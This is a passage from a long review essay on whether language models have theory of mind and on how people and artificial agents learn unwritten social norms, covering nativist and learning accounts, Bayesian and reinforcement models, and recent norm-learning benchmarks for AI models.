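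The models did match people on a smaller effect. People were more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks the book is in the..." than after "John looks for the book in the...", and the size of this effect was close to the middle of the models' range. Trott and colleagues suggest that people often write "thinks" when the belief is doubtful or wrong, which a model could learn from word patterns alone. Keeping track of who knows what may require representing the whole situation.

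The study therefore supports a partial role for language in human theory of mind. These models are also trained on far more words than any person hears, so they do badly on the data test. GPT-5's higher scores are inconclusive because it had further training in reasoning and OpenAI has not published its training data.

### The contrast with the brain

In the brain-imaging studies that Sahin and colleagues review, the right temporoparietal junction responds substantially more to stories about false beliefs than to matching stories about out-of-date photographs, maps or signs. Many researchers take this as evidence that the brain has mechanisms dedicated to thinking about minds. Others have asked whether the difference reflects demands on working memory instead.

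This region and Qwen's divergence heads also seem to carry different kinds of information. In a 2022 study by Bio and colleagues, activity patterns in the region reflected the content of a person's supposed belief, but not whether the belief was true. The divergence heads do almost the reverse, signaling that a representation is out of date while the retrieval heads carry the content.

These findings still do not directly conflict. Subtracting the response to photographs from the response to beliefs removes whatever the two tasks share, so it would hide a general divergence detector elsewhere in the brain. Patching identifies parts that affect the answer, and Sahin and colleagues found a large overlap but did not rule out the involvement of other parts. People could have both a general way to keep outdated information separate from current facts and a special system for minds. However, the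 imaging results make it unlikely that people rely only on a mechanism like Qwen's.

### Does a general mechanism count as theory of mind?

If theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs and predict behaviour from them, a general mechanism can be part of it. A cashier is adding up prices even if she would use the same arithmetic for distances. Similarly, a model that works out where Alice will look has tracked her belief, even if it would use the same attention heads to work out what a photograph shows. Heyes makes a similar argument about social learning, where a process can take social information as input without being specific to social life.

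Some psychologists define theory of mind more narrowly, as a domain-specific set of concepts for understanding agents. De Haan and colleagues also cite the criterion that no simpler process should be able to explain success on a valid test. Sahin and colleagues' results suggest that simple false-belief tasks fail this criterion for language models. A photograph has no goals and does not act on what it shows, so a mechanism that handles Alice and a photograph in the same way leaves out much of what it means for Alice to have a mind.

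The broader definition seems more useful for artificial agents, but it requires more than these experiments tested. Alice's belief predicts where she will go only when combined with her desire for tacos. The question "Where would Alice go to find the truck?" assumes that desire, so a model can answer by reporting where she last saw the truck. Divergence detection could supply the beliefs for inverse planning, but it can't explain how a model would infer her desires. Li and colleagues give an example of what may still be missing, in which a model correctly reports that its negotiation partner wants firewood and then offers water.

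### From mid-sized models to the strongest

Prakash and colleagues also found the lookback pattern in Llama-3.1-405B, which has almost thirty times as many weights as Qwen2.5-14B. Very small models may be unable to infer a character's beliefs from what the character saw at all. Steele and colleagues found that this ability became reliable between 3 and 7 billion weights. Sahin and colleagues tested only two models, and used steering on only one of them.

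Size is a poor guide to performance above that point. On the false-belief items of *OmniToM* (2026), open models with 8 to 123 billion parameters scored from 48 to 86 per cent, and one with 24 billion did better than one with 123 billion. GPT-5 scored 89 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 96 per cent. The patching studies also used very regular stories. Sahin and colleagues cite results from a program that searched for stories that were difficult for models. On these, GPT-4o was right only 9 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was never right. A mechanism that works in simple stories may not work reliably when characters repeatedly enter and leave.

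The strongest models also reason in writing, which could change how the parts work together. In de Haan and colleagues' tests, Claude's reasoning listed what had happened and which characters knew about it. Once a model has written "Ama didn't know", it can read her belief from its own text instead of inferring it from the story, which would turn what Steele and colleagues call an inferred belief into a stated one. The written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal the mechanism, though, because models do not always write down the reasoning that produced their answer. Researchers would have to patch the model's activity while it was writing, and outsiders can't do that with models whose weights are private.

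## Do people have a special mental system for norms?

People learn the rules of a new office, mostly follow them even when nobody is watching, and get annoyed with colleagues who don't. Researchers disagree about whether this requires a special mental system, much as they disagree about whether understanding beliefs does. Nativists think people evolved a mental system for norms, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts with a radical empiricism about morality. Others think general learning and a good deal of upbringing are enough.

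### An innate norm system

*A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (Sripada and Stich, 2012), a chapter first published in 2006, proposes the best-known nativist model, which has two innate mechanisms. The acquisition mechanism detects behaviour that indicates a norm, infers what the norm is, and passes it to the implementation mechanism. The implementation mechanism stores the norm in a database, detects breaches, and motivates people to comply and to punish those who don't. Both motives are intrinsic, meaning that people want to comply or punish for its own sake, not only for any benefit to themselves.

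In the kitchen, the newcomer's acquisition mechanism might infer the rule "leave the blue mug alone" from the frown. Once the rule was in her database, she would be reluctant to use the mug even when she was alone, and she would feel some anger if the next newcomer filled it, without anyone having to teach her that anger. Sripada and Stich think the acquisition mechanism works automatically from early childhood but may gradually turn off after adolescence, in which case an adult newcomer would need some other way to learn.

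In this model, the machinery is innate but the rules are learned, so the genome would not have to encode particular rules. Sripada and Stich do not specify which cues indicate a norm. Punishment can't be the only one, because children learn some rules without ever seeing anybody break them. Sripada and Stich also leave open how the database stores a rule. It might hold sentences, or typical examples that people compare with new cases. If people consult only the examples that recent events have brought to mind, the same person could judge the same act differently on different days. In Marr's terms, the model describes what a norm system does but not the algorithm it uses.

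### The case for innateness

Sripada and Stich draw on four kinds of evidence, beginning with the fact that every known society has norms. The norms themselves vary widely. The Semai of the Malaysian rainforest forbid even insults, while the Yanomamö of South America allow people to settle disputes with violence. An innate system for learning local rules would produce this pattern. Norms also regulate things that affect survival and reproduction, such as food, status and sex.

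The third kind of evidence is how early norms appear in children. Between the ages of three and five, children can tell normative rules from other social rules. Much of the variation in fairness between 15 small-scale societies was already present by the age of nine. Children also enforce rules. In experiments that Heyes (2024) discusses in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, an adult uses an object in one way, and then a puppet uses it in another. Three-year-olds often protest, saying things like "No, it does not go like this!" Six-year-olds will accept a loss to punish someone for dividing things unequally between other people. Adults seldom teach children to punish, so Sripada and Stich take this behaviour as a sign of innate motivation.

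The fourth kind of evidence concerns intrinsic motivation, and the best of it comes from economic games. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had 240 people play a game in groups of four. Each player received 20 units and could keep them or invest them in a project that paid every group member 0.4 units for each unit invested. If everyone invested everything, each player ended up with 4 × 20 × 0.4 = 32 units, but a player who kept all 20 while the others invested everything got 20 + (3 × 20 × 0.4) = 44.

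In one version, players could then pay 1 unit to take 3 units from another player. The groups changed after every round and everyone was anonymous, so punishers could not expect to benefit from an offender's better behaviour later. Yet 84.3 per cent of players punished someone at least once in six rounds, and 34.3 per cent did so at least five times. In other games, people paid to punish unfairness that had not affected them.

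### Ordinary learning and a cognitive gadget

Heyes agrees that norms are universal and important, and that people sometimes punish for its own sake, but she disputes that any of this requires innate mental mechanisms specific to norms. She also objects to defining norms as rules, because this encourages researchers to assume that people have something like sentences in their heads. She instead defines normativity by three kinds of behaviour: complying with what a group approves of, enforcing it on others, and commenting on what people ought to do. Researchers can then ask which processes produce each one.

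In Heyes's account, young children comply with norms and enforce them through implicit processes that are fast, automatic and shared with many other animals. These processes also serve many purposes besides norms. A child who gives away a toy and gets a hug becomes more likely to give, just as a child who reaches for a toy and gets it becomes more likely to reach. Heyes also explains how such learning could produce intrinsic motivation. A Victorian child who repeatedly got smiles for standing up when an adult entered would come to associate the feeling of standing up with those smiles. Eventually the feeling itself would become pleasant, and the child would stand up without expecting a reward.

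Enforcement could be even simpler. People and other animals tend to like familiar things and to find unexpected events unpleasant. Breaches of a norm are usually less familiar than compliance, so they put observers in a worse mood and make them less friendly to the offender. That unfriendliness discourages breaches, even if the observers have no rule in mind and don't intend to punish anyone.

Explicit processes become more influential in middle childhood, as children learn to think about what other people expect of them. Heyes argues that children build this thinking from theory of mind and general reasoning, largely through conversation. The result is a cognitive gadget specifically for norms, which people acquire from their culture rather than their genes. With it, a child who once felt only uneasy after failing to help can feel guilty, and can feel indignant when someone else fails to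 help.

### Does the evidence require a norm system?

Heyes offers other explanations for each kind of evidence. Societies could have arrived at roughly similar norms independently, because they face similar problems of cooperation and people everywhere have similar abilities to learn. The importance of norms is only weak evidence that people have an innate system for them, because reading is also important in many societies and is too recent for people to have evolved a system for it.

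Early development is evidence of innateness only if children have had too little opportunity to learn. Heyes points out that adults teach infants to share, and also reveal their attitudes through emotional reactions and casual remarks without meaning to teach. Nativists would have to show that these opportunities to learn are not enough to explain the early development.

The economic games may exaggerate how willing people are to punish, since players know an experimenter is watching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes studies in which people recorded the norm violations they came across in daily life. They seldom confronted offenders and more often gossiped about or avoided them. Those who did confront someone were often victims themselves or cared about the victim. Heyes accepts the result of an experiment in which adults paid to punish offenders who would never know about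 it, so the adults can't have been trying to deter them. But the punishment may reflect a taste for aggression, which doesn't require a norm system, since rats, mice and hamsters will work for a chance to fight.

Her most direct evidence against a separate system is that people confuse what is common with what is right. When researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that a group listened to a certain kind of music, the children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some said it wasn't allowed. Adults who learned about an invented hunting tool, the "stagnar", based their idea of a normal stagnar partly on the usual length and partly on which lengths were good for hunting. A database reserved for norms should exclude information about what is merely common. In the kitchen example, Bayes' theorem implied that a week in which nobody used the blue mug was almost no evidence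 of a rule, but these results suggest that a real newcomer might well treat it as a rule.

A nativist could reply that an evolved norm detector would tend to find too many norms, because missing a real norm was more harmful than obeying an imaginary one. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a similar argument about children who copy even the steps they know to be unnecessary. The extra copying wastes some effort, but it may benefit their community by passing on its norms more reliably. Heyes would call the nativist's reply a fudge unless nativists specified when such errors were useful and showed that people make them in those conditions.

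Critics have also argued that a gadget this useful would have become innate, because natural selection would have favoured children who needed less experience to acquire it. Heyes replies that this does not seem to have happened even with fear of snakes, a standard example of learning that evolution has prepared people for. Snakes attract attention more readily than flowers do, but a learned fear of snakes fades at the same rate as other learned fears. Evolution seems to have changed what people notice rather than how they learn. The snake evidence counts against the claim that gadgets must become innate, but it is only indirect evidence about norms.

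### Poverty and wealth

Heyes bases her test of the two theories on Noam Chomsky's "poverty of the stimulus" argument about language. If children acquire an ability before they have had enough information to learn it, they probably inherit part of it genetically. If they have had enough information, which Heyes calls "wealth of the stimulus", they probably learned the ability, either on their own or from their culture. Researchers can separate these sources by comparing children of different ages, people within one society, whole societies, or species, and checking whether the ability varies with the opportunities to learn it.

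Some comparisons suggest that culture contributes to explicit thinking about norms. From the age of three, children in China favour people they have seen helping others, while children in Germany do so from the age of five. Six-year-olds usually can't work out the moral of a story, but they can when they explain the story to an adult. Children also use more words like "must" and "should" when their parents do, though this is weaker evidence because parents and children also share genes.

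Modified puppet experiments could better test why young children enforce norms. Heyes suspects that children protest because the puppet's action is unfamiliar and they expect approval for restoring the familiar one. If so, they should protest less when both actions are equally familiar. They should even protest when the puppet copies the adult, if researchers have first rewarded them for doing the opposite of what adults do. Neither change should have much effect on children who have inferred a rule. Such a test is needed because a finding reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia fits both explanations. Children who understood normative language better at 18 months enforced norms more at two and a half, but they may have understood "must" as stating a rule or simply learned that it gets people to stop.

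### The cost of surprise

In *The sense of should*, Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) propose that norms feel binding because we anticipate uncertainty about how others will react if we break them. A brain uses energy to process information it did not predict, and other people are a major source of such information. They become more predictable when we behave as they expect. If the newcomer takes a white mug, she can be fairly sure that nobody will react, but if she takes the blue one, she might get a frown, a joke or an awkward conversation.

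Theory of mind is central to their account, because the newcomer has to work out what her colleagues expect of her. The account could also explain why common behaviour comes to seem right, without assuming a mechanism for detecting norms. Theriault-Brown, in *Our brains use morality to save energy*, extends the idea to people who die for a cause. The energy they save can't make up for their deaths, so the feeling that a behaviour is right must persist even where it no longer serves its original purpose.

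Tummolini and Pezzulo (2021), in *The epistemic value of conformity*, consider the wish to reduce uncertainty an inherently fragile motive for conforming. The kitchen example may show one reason. If the newcomer used the blue mug every morning, her colleagues would come to expect it, and she would come to expect their frowns. She would have little uncertainty left to avoid, but she would still be breaking the rule. The account seems to need a further motive, such as a dislike of disapproval, to explain why she stops.

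### Many ways to keep a norm

Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, doubt that any one set of processes underlies all norms. They start from normative regularities, which they define as patterns of conformity that members of a community maintain through their responses to one another. This definition covers even Mormon crickets, which march together because each one chases the cricket in front and flees the one behind, which might eat it.

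People can also conform without thinking about a rule. Skiers mostly stay on the marked runs because those lead to the lifts and the car park, whether or not they know going elsewhere is forbidden. In the office, one colleague may leave the blue mug alone because somebody told him to, and another because it is hard to reach. The person who frowned may have wanted to teach the offender a lesson or to impress the others. Any of these motives would help maintain the norm, and a norm supported by several of them may be harder to dislodge.

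A nativist could accept this variety and still argue that the processes evolved to work together as one system. Westra and Andrews call this weak pluralism. They defend strong pluralism, the view that the processes don't share a function and aren't closely integrated. They acknowledge that this view makes few general predictions, so researchers have to test it one norm at a time.

In an experiment that Heyes describes, people who had experienced institutions that effectively punished selfishness gave more in later games, but they were no more likely to punish others for failing to give. If the rule had entered a database that produces motives both to comply and to punish, both should have increased. A nativist could answer that these people had learned what benefited them without adopting the rule. Still, the result shows that compliance can change without a change in willingness to punish.

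### What a builder would have to supply

| Account | What to build in | What the agent could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sripada and Stich | a norm detector, a database, and motives to comply and punish | the local rules |
| Heyes | general learning, attention to people and sensitivity to social rewards | the local rules and how to think about them |
| Theriault and colleagues | prediction and a cost for uncertainty | what others expect |
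| Westra and Andrews | different processes for different norms | much of what each norm requires |

An engineer who built an agent on Sripada and Stich's model would have to settle the questions it leaves open, such as which cues indicate a norm. But the agent might then retain a rule after a single correction, and the engineer might be able to read the rules it had stored. The engineer could also leave out the motive to punish, to get an agent that complied with norms but did not enforce them.

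On Heyes's account, an agent would depend heavily on its upbringing and would need people to reward it, correct it and talk with it about what they expect. The order of learning might matter too, because Heyes thinks that children would struggle to understand what others expect of them if they had not already learned to comply with norms and enforce them. Language models learn largely in the opposite order, starting with vast amounts of written commentary. If the order matters for machines as well, they may learn to state norms before they can follow them reliably. Leibo, Levine and colleagues note in *I Know I Should* that researchers still disagree about whether current designs can achieve normative competence at all.

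An agent that relied on general learning would keep revising its norms, which would be useful when the mug's owner left the company but dangerous if people began to reward harmful behaviour. In *Two neurocomputational building blocks of social norm compliance*, Colombo (2013) accepts that agents of the kind he describes can learn "irrational" or even "immoral" norms. A database would have the same problem if it accepted whatever rules the community had. Under either design, the agent would need some other basis for rejecting a bad norm.

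Gonzalez-Cabrera (2022), in *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, combines parts of both approaches. He represents a norm by how widely it applies, how far people follow it for its own sake, and how little deviation they tolerate. An agent could learn these three values by reinforcement, but it would also need a capacity to share goals and intentions with others. He suggests measuring intrinsic motivation by how much compliance depends on outside rewards. An engineer could stop rewarding the agent and see whether it still left the blue mug alone. That would test whether the motive had become intrinsic, but not where it came from, because the Victorian child would also pass.

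## How can an agent infer an unwritten rule?

Even if people inherit a mental system for norms, they have to learn the local norms. There are two main computational accounts of how an agent could do this. In the reinforcement account, disapproval lowers the value of an act until the agent stops choosing it. In the Bayesian account, the agent considers several rules the community might have and works out which best explain what people do. Either could give an agent some normative competence, which is the ability to infer a community's norms from conduct and sanctions and to act on them.

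### Learning from disapproval

In the kitchen example, two frowns lowered the newcomer's value for the blue mug from 0.5 to −0.04. *How we learn social norms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of correction as the second of three stages. A learner first watches other people to form a rough idea of what they expect. She then tries things out and corrects the idea when people smile, reprimand her or leave her out. Finally, she adopts the norm as her own, or at least as a default.

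Learning from disapproval can be safer and faster than learning from an action's consequences. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* gives the example of a child who might eat a poisonous mushroom. Learning from the mushroom's effects could be fatal, whereas a scolding is harmless and immediate. Similarly, a farmer whose crop fails may not know whether to blame the seed, the weather or the planting, but an experienced neighbour can object while the farmer is still planting. Early humans could have passed on norms in this way before they had complex language, provided those who scolded had little reason to mislead.

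People can also learn what a group does by correcting their predictions, even when nobody approves or disapproves. In *Learning how to behave* (Hertz, 2021), 276 people played an online game with three computer-controlled players. Everyone moved around a grid collecting stars, and a player could give up a move to "zap" someone in the same row or column. For some participants, a zap put its target out of play for three turns, while for others it gave the target a small bonus. The computer-controlled players either zapped often or avoided zapping. After 70 turns, a new group with the opposite habit replaced them.

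In the first half, participants zapped more if the other players did. After switching groups, they adjusted to the new group in every condition except one, where people who had started among harmful zappers kept zapping after joining a group that left everyone alone.

Hertz explains this with a model in which participants estimate the probability Z that another player will zap. They use one learning rate for acts and another for omissions:

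Z ← Z + α₁(1 − Z) after a zap

Z ← Z + α₂(0 − Z) after a player passes up the chance to zap

When zaps were harmful, the average learning rates were 0.41 for acts and 0.12 for omissions. If Z started at 0.45, a single zap would raise it to 0.68, but a single omission would lower it only to 0.40. When zaps were helpful, the rates were 0.44 and 0.30. People therefore learned more from others' acts than from their omissions, and they were slowest to learn that others were refraining from harm. That would explain why some of them kept zapping in a peaceful group.

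In the best-fitting model, participants also generalised from one player's behaviour to the rest of the group, to varying degrees. They generalised more from harmful zaps than from helpful ones, and more from failures to help than from failures to harm. Good behaviour mostly affected their view of the player responsible.

The computer-controlled players never approved or disapproved of what participants did, so the experiment is about learning what a group does rather than what it permits. Its results still matter for the kitchen, because a ban on the blue mug shows mainly in people not using it. A newcomer who learned at rates similar to the participants' would learn the ban more slowly than a custom of rinsing cups.

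### Weighing candidate rules

Suppose the newcomer reasons by Bayes' rule and starts with a probability of 0.1 that the blue mug is forbidden. The cupboard holds five mugs, so without a ban she expects each person to take the blue one 20 per cent of the time. Under a ban she expects 5 per cent, since people sometimes break rules. If someone takes it, she expects a frown with probability 0.8 under a ban and 0.02 otherwise. She watches ten people choose other mugs. Then a colleague takes the blue one, and somebody frowns at him.

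| What she sees | Probability under a ban | Probability without one | Belief in the ban afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 0.10 |
| Ten choices, none of them blue | 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 | 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Someone takes the blue mug | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| Someone frowns at him | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.86 |

The colleague's choice is evidence against a ban, but the frown is stronger evidence for one, because a frown is 40 times as likely with a ban as without one.

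This calculation leaves out the possibility that the mug is merely unpopular. Suppose the newcomer gives that a probability of 0.1, which leaves 0.8 for an ordinary mug. The ten choices now raise her belief in a ban only to 0.29, because they are equally likely if the mug is unpopular. The frown still brings it to 0.86. Compliance is weak evidence when people might have another reason for it, and a sanction can rule that reason out.

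*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) tested whether people reason in roughly this way. It extended inverse planning by treating norms as causes of behaviour that everyone in the same setting shares, while desires belong to individuals. One person who avoids the blue mug may just dislike it, but if ten people avoid it, a single norm can explain what would otherwise require ten separate dislikes. An observer can therefore combine evidence about a norm from many people, even if she knows nothing about them.

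Their 200 participants read two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table, and Casey, who has been watching, can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the other, Avery drops paper in the street in front of a witness. Like the newcomer's, participants' belief in the norm fell after someone broke it and rose again if the witness objected.

Tan and Ong also compared three models of how norms work. A norm might change only what people want, change what they do regardless of what they want, or do both. Participants thought that a norm would make people want to comply, and that it would make compliance more likely even among those who didn't want to. Both findings support the combined model, which also fitted judgments about littering best (a correlation of 0.93, against 0.89 and 0.83 for the others). But it was the worst of the three at fitting judgments about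 the tray, where a model without norms did just as well. Many participants were already sure of the norms before they saw anyone act. This left little room for their belief to rise, so an unfamiliar setting would be a better test.

### Many possible rules

Participants in that study had to consider one norm at a time, whereas the artificial agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) consider 68 possible norms. The agents live in a simulated world where they eat apples, a river slowly fills with dirt, and each agent has its own territory. Some of the possible norms are prohibitions, such as a ban on entering a square with apples in someone else's territory. Others are obligations with a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, once more than 30 per cent of the river is dirty, an agent in the role of cleaner has to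 clean it within 20 steps.

The learner updates its belief in each norm ν separately:

P(ν | actions) ∝ P(actions | ν) × P(ν)

The learner computes the likelihood, P(actions | ν), as inverse planning does, by working out what an agent that wanted apples and obeyed the norm ν would probably do. If agents keep walking around apples they could easily have eaten, a norm against taking those apples becomes more probable. The learner also assumes that everyone else already knows the norms. This assumption is not always true, but it means the learner doesn't have to infer each agent's beliefs about the norms.

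In one experiment, the learner watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. It learned most of the norms within 300 steps, without seeing any sanctions, whereas agents that learn norms by model-free reinforcement have needed millions of steps. It had trouble learning that the farmer was obliged to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay, and the learner often took the farmer's failures as evidence that there was no such obligation.

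By the end, the learner had found 83 per cent of the real norms, but only 32 per cent of the norms it had adopted were real. Some of its mistakes came from coincidences. For example, regular cleaning kept the river from becoming more than 55 per cent dirty, so the agents never moved in those conditions, and the learner concluded that moving then was forbidden. People make a similar mistake when they assume that common behaviour is right.

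Other mistakes arose because the learner judged each norm as if it were the only one. This shortcut takes only 68 calculations, whereas the 68 possible norms can form 2⁶⁸, or about 300 billion billion, different sets, far too many to compare. But the learner then can't take into account that one norm already explains the evidence for another, so it may adopt a rule about a river that is 40 per cent dirty as well as the real one about 30 per cent.

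A Bayesian learner also needs a prior for every norm, and the newcomer's prior of 0.1 was invented. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, avoid priors by using Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets an agent leave part of its belief uncommitted. Their program learns norms from sentences such as "You should not eat on the bus." Suppose it commits 0.6 to the claim that eating there is forbidden and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. The probability that eating is forbidden then lies between 0.6 and 1. A second, equally reliable speaker who says the same raises the lower limit to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84.

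The theory can also represent ambiguous evidence. Olson and Forbus imagine a child who sees another child throw peanut shells on a restaurant floor without anyone objecting. Throwing shells might be required there or only allowed, and an agent can assign belief to "required or allowed" without dividing it between the two. Their program records how common an act is separately from whether people permit it, so it can learn that cheating is both common and wrong. But the program depends on someone stating the norm, and people in an office kitchen seldom do that.

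### Using both mechanisms

Reinforcement requires very little computation, since the agent only has to adjust one number after each outcome. It generalises poorly because each number applies to one particular act. Lowering the value of using the blue mug does not lower the value of using its owner's plate, although a rule about other people's belongings would cover both. A Bayesian learner can infer such a rule, but only if the rule is already among its candidates, and it has to work out what people would do under each candidate.

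Standard reinforcement learning also has trouble using sanctions against other people. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) stresses that a sanction informs everyone who sees or hears about it, as well as its target. A vicarious prediction error partly solves this problem, but the newcomer would still learn about one mug at a time.

Colombo proposes that a Bayesian system in the brain works out what kind of social situation the person is in, and a reinforcement learning system uses that information to decide what to do. Each system learns by reducing prediction errors, of which there are three kinds. Colombo's example is a visitor to a foreign country who doesn't know how much to tip. Sensory prediction errors, mismatches between what she expects to see and what she sees, help her recognise that she is in a restaurant and that the person approaching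 is a waitress.

At first she relies on model-based choice. She builds a map of what her actions lead to, such as the quality of service at each table and the waitress's reaction to each tip. When an action leads to a particular situation, she raises her estimate T of the probability that it will do so again:

T ← T + η(1 − T)

Here η is a learning rate, and the bracket holds a state prediction error. If she thought the left-hand table had a 0.5 chance of good service and then gets it, a learning rate of 0.2 raises her estimate to 0.6. She can then search the map for the course of action that best balances her money against a friendly goodbye.

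After many meals, a diner has learned a value for each size of tip from reward prediction errors, so she can leave 10 per cent without thinking about what the waitress expects. Colombo predicts that people can comply with norms purely from habit, contrary to theories in which compliance always depends on what people expect of one another. Such habits would save effort but could persist after the reasons for them are gone.

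Colombo presents this as a hypothesis, based mostly on separate evidence for its parts. Oldenburg and Tan suggest a similar division for artificial agents, which could infer rules by Bayesian reasoning and use reinforcement learning to acquire the routines for following them, and perhaps the motivation to do so. They also think it is worth separating two functions of sanctions, which are to provide evidence that a norm exists and to give agents a reason to obey it.

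### A test with arbitrary norms

Language models' training text describes many norms, so a good answer about queueing or tipping may come from that text. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn a new norm, using 50 arbitrary ones invented for the purpose. Some restrict where agents may go, such as a rule that everyone must leave by the left-hand door. Others allow movement only on even-numbered turns, require a zigzag queue, or assign seats by shirt colour.

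The agent enters a simulated café as a newcomer and has to reach a goal, such as the counter or a chair, and then leave. Other agents are doing the same, and at least one of them breaks the hidden norm. A red cross appears beside any agent that breaks it. The newcomer loses 20 points each time it breaks the norm and earns 10 for each goal it reaches. It has 200 steps to learn the norm, and at every step it writes down its best guess and how confident it is.

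The researchers then hold the last guess fixed and test the newcomer in new episodes, in the same café and in other places such as a library or a bank. In each episode, taking the shortest route would break the norm. Joint success means reaching both goals without ever breaking the norm.

| Newcomer | Joint success in the same café (%) | Joint success elsewhere (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
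| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, the best of four small open models | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Deep reinforcement learning, the better of two networks | 12.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol when told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| People, best result for each norm | 88.0 | 88.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol did more than twice as well when it was given the norm, so most of its difficulty lay in working the norm out. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, and the human figure uses only the best result for each norm, because Li and colleagues wanted to show that the tasks were solvable. Typical people may do considerably worse. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the scores no longer represent the best that AI can do.

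The reinforcement learning agents directly test learning from punishment. The researchers trained a separate network for each norm over a million steps. Without penalties, the two types of network completed 98 to 100 per cent of their goals in the café but usually broke the norm on the way. Penalties reduced goal completion to 11 and 16 per cent, while the share of goals completed without breaking the norm rose only from 7 to 8 per cent for one type and from 9 to 13 per cent for the other. Both types spent more than half their steps waiting. The penalties had discouraged movement in general without teaching the networks which moves were forbidden. The comparison also included a penalty for collisions, so some of the waiting may have had nothing to do with norms.

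### Which evidence language models use

The better models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the models kept breaking norms and being sanctioned. Their guesses improved most after they broke a norm themselves, less after other agents broke one, and hardly at all after other agents complied. People mostly reported learning by watching others, or equally from watching others and from their own experience.

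In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. Every real violation received a red cross, so a single move that broke this supposed rule without receiving one was enough to refute it. Other agents made 173 such moves, but the model revised its belief only after it received a sanction itself.

The design of the test may exaggerate this weakness. Each prompt included a record of the last ten steps, plus up to five earlier steps on which the newcomer had been sanctioned. The record listed other agents' positions but not their sanctions, so a model had later access to those sanctions only if it had mentioned them in its reasoning or its guess.

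Models also wrote down too many rules, like the Bayesian learner in the apple world. In Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43 per cent of the rules had no basis in the real norm, and another 29 per cent restated the task. For instance, the model might correctly describe how to queue and then invent a rule about which way to leave.

Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, found more learning from other people's behaviour. They placed models in simulated group chats with hidden norms, such as answering bad news with dark humour instead of sympathy. Claude Opus 4.7 apologised or changed course after 84.3 per cent of sanctions, while the four open models did so after 58 to 72 per cent. Models responded less often to mockery than to direct criticism. The more examples of a norm Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had seen before first breaking it, the less often they broke it afterwards. The open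 models showed no such pattern.

The two tests differ in ways that could explain this. In the chats, models could reread the whole conversation, and the norms were the kind real groups have. The link with earlier examples is also only a correlation, since a model that happened to suit a group would break its norm later and less often. Models kept some habits whatever the group did. They complied 99 per cent of the time when the norm was to use informal names, but only 64 per cent when it was to use formal ones.

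In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) had a model join a group as a newcomer and discuss difficult exam questions. The group shared its reasoning only with members who followed an arbitrary norm, such as writing "brimble" for "because", and replied "No response." to anyone else. Models that had only a record of earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the norm. They did better with an added component that looked for a norm in the group's messages and rewrote the newcomer's messages to match.

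The researchers then gave the group some harmless habits as well as the real norm. In one case, the norm required a certain symbol, but members also habitually used another symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer's description of the norm included all four. Comparing accepted messages with rejected ones reduced this copying but did not stop it, and the copying continued even when the researchers penalised it. Children also copy unnecessary actions, but less often when copying has a downside.

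In NormGym, GPT-5.6 Sol was better at ignoring such habits. Li and colleagues chose eight norms it had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that was never sanctioned, such as using the same door. The model still scored 100 per cent on six of the eight norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. But it had already learned these norms without the distraction, so the test was easier than Wynn and colleagues' test. A newcomer can also copy an odd word directly from a message, whereas most compliance in the café consists of not doing something, and Hertz found that people are also slow to learn from inaction.

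Training has helped only a little so far. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Training it to judge whether other agents' moves broke a norm raised its accuracy at that task from 53 to 80 per cent, but its joint success stayed at zero. Training it both to judge moves and to choose them raised joint success to 13.7 per cent. Even then, the model's guesses hardly changed when other agents complied or received sanctions.

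## How do norms arise and last among learning agents?

Li and colleagues tested newcomers to a café that already had a norm, and Oldenburg and Tan's learner assumed that everyone around it knew the rules. But the first person to hold a norm can't have learned it from other people's conduct or sanctions.

In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025) propose that a norm can begin as advice and become a rule as people pass it on. Suppose someone tells a newcomer not to use the blue mug because it leaks. The newcomer later tells another person not to use it but leaves out the reason, and that person takes the advice for a rule.

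### From advice to prohibition

The proposal relies on two tendencies. First, teachers try to be useful in few words, so they might say "Don't eat the berries" without giving the reason. A teacher who never heard the reason can't pass it on, so once it is left out, it is usually lost for good. Second, learners tend to interpret an instruction given without a reason as a rule.

To test this, Partington and colleagues told participants about the Glerks, yellow creatures for whom purple berries are poisonous. Participants imagined being a Glerk parent and wrote what they would tell their child. They then rated statements such as "It is forbidden for Glerks to eat purple berries" from 1 to 6. Each person in the next generation did the same after reading one randomly chosen message from the previous generation instead of the original text. The chains ran for four generations of 90 people each,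 in five versions of the story with different dangers.

People who read the original text without writing a message gave an average rating of 3.48 for "forbidden" and 3.21 for "punished", both just below the midpoint of 3.5. By the fourth generation, the averages had risen to 4.32 and 3.82. Over the generations, more messages stated only the instruction and fewer gave the reason.

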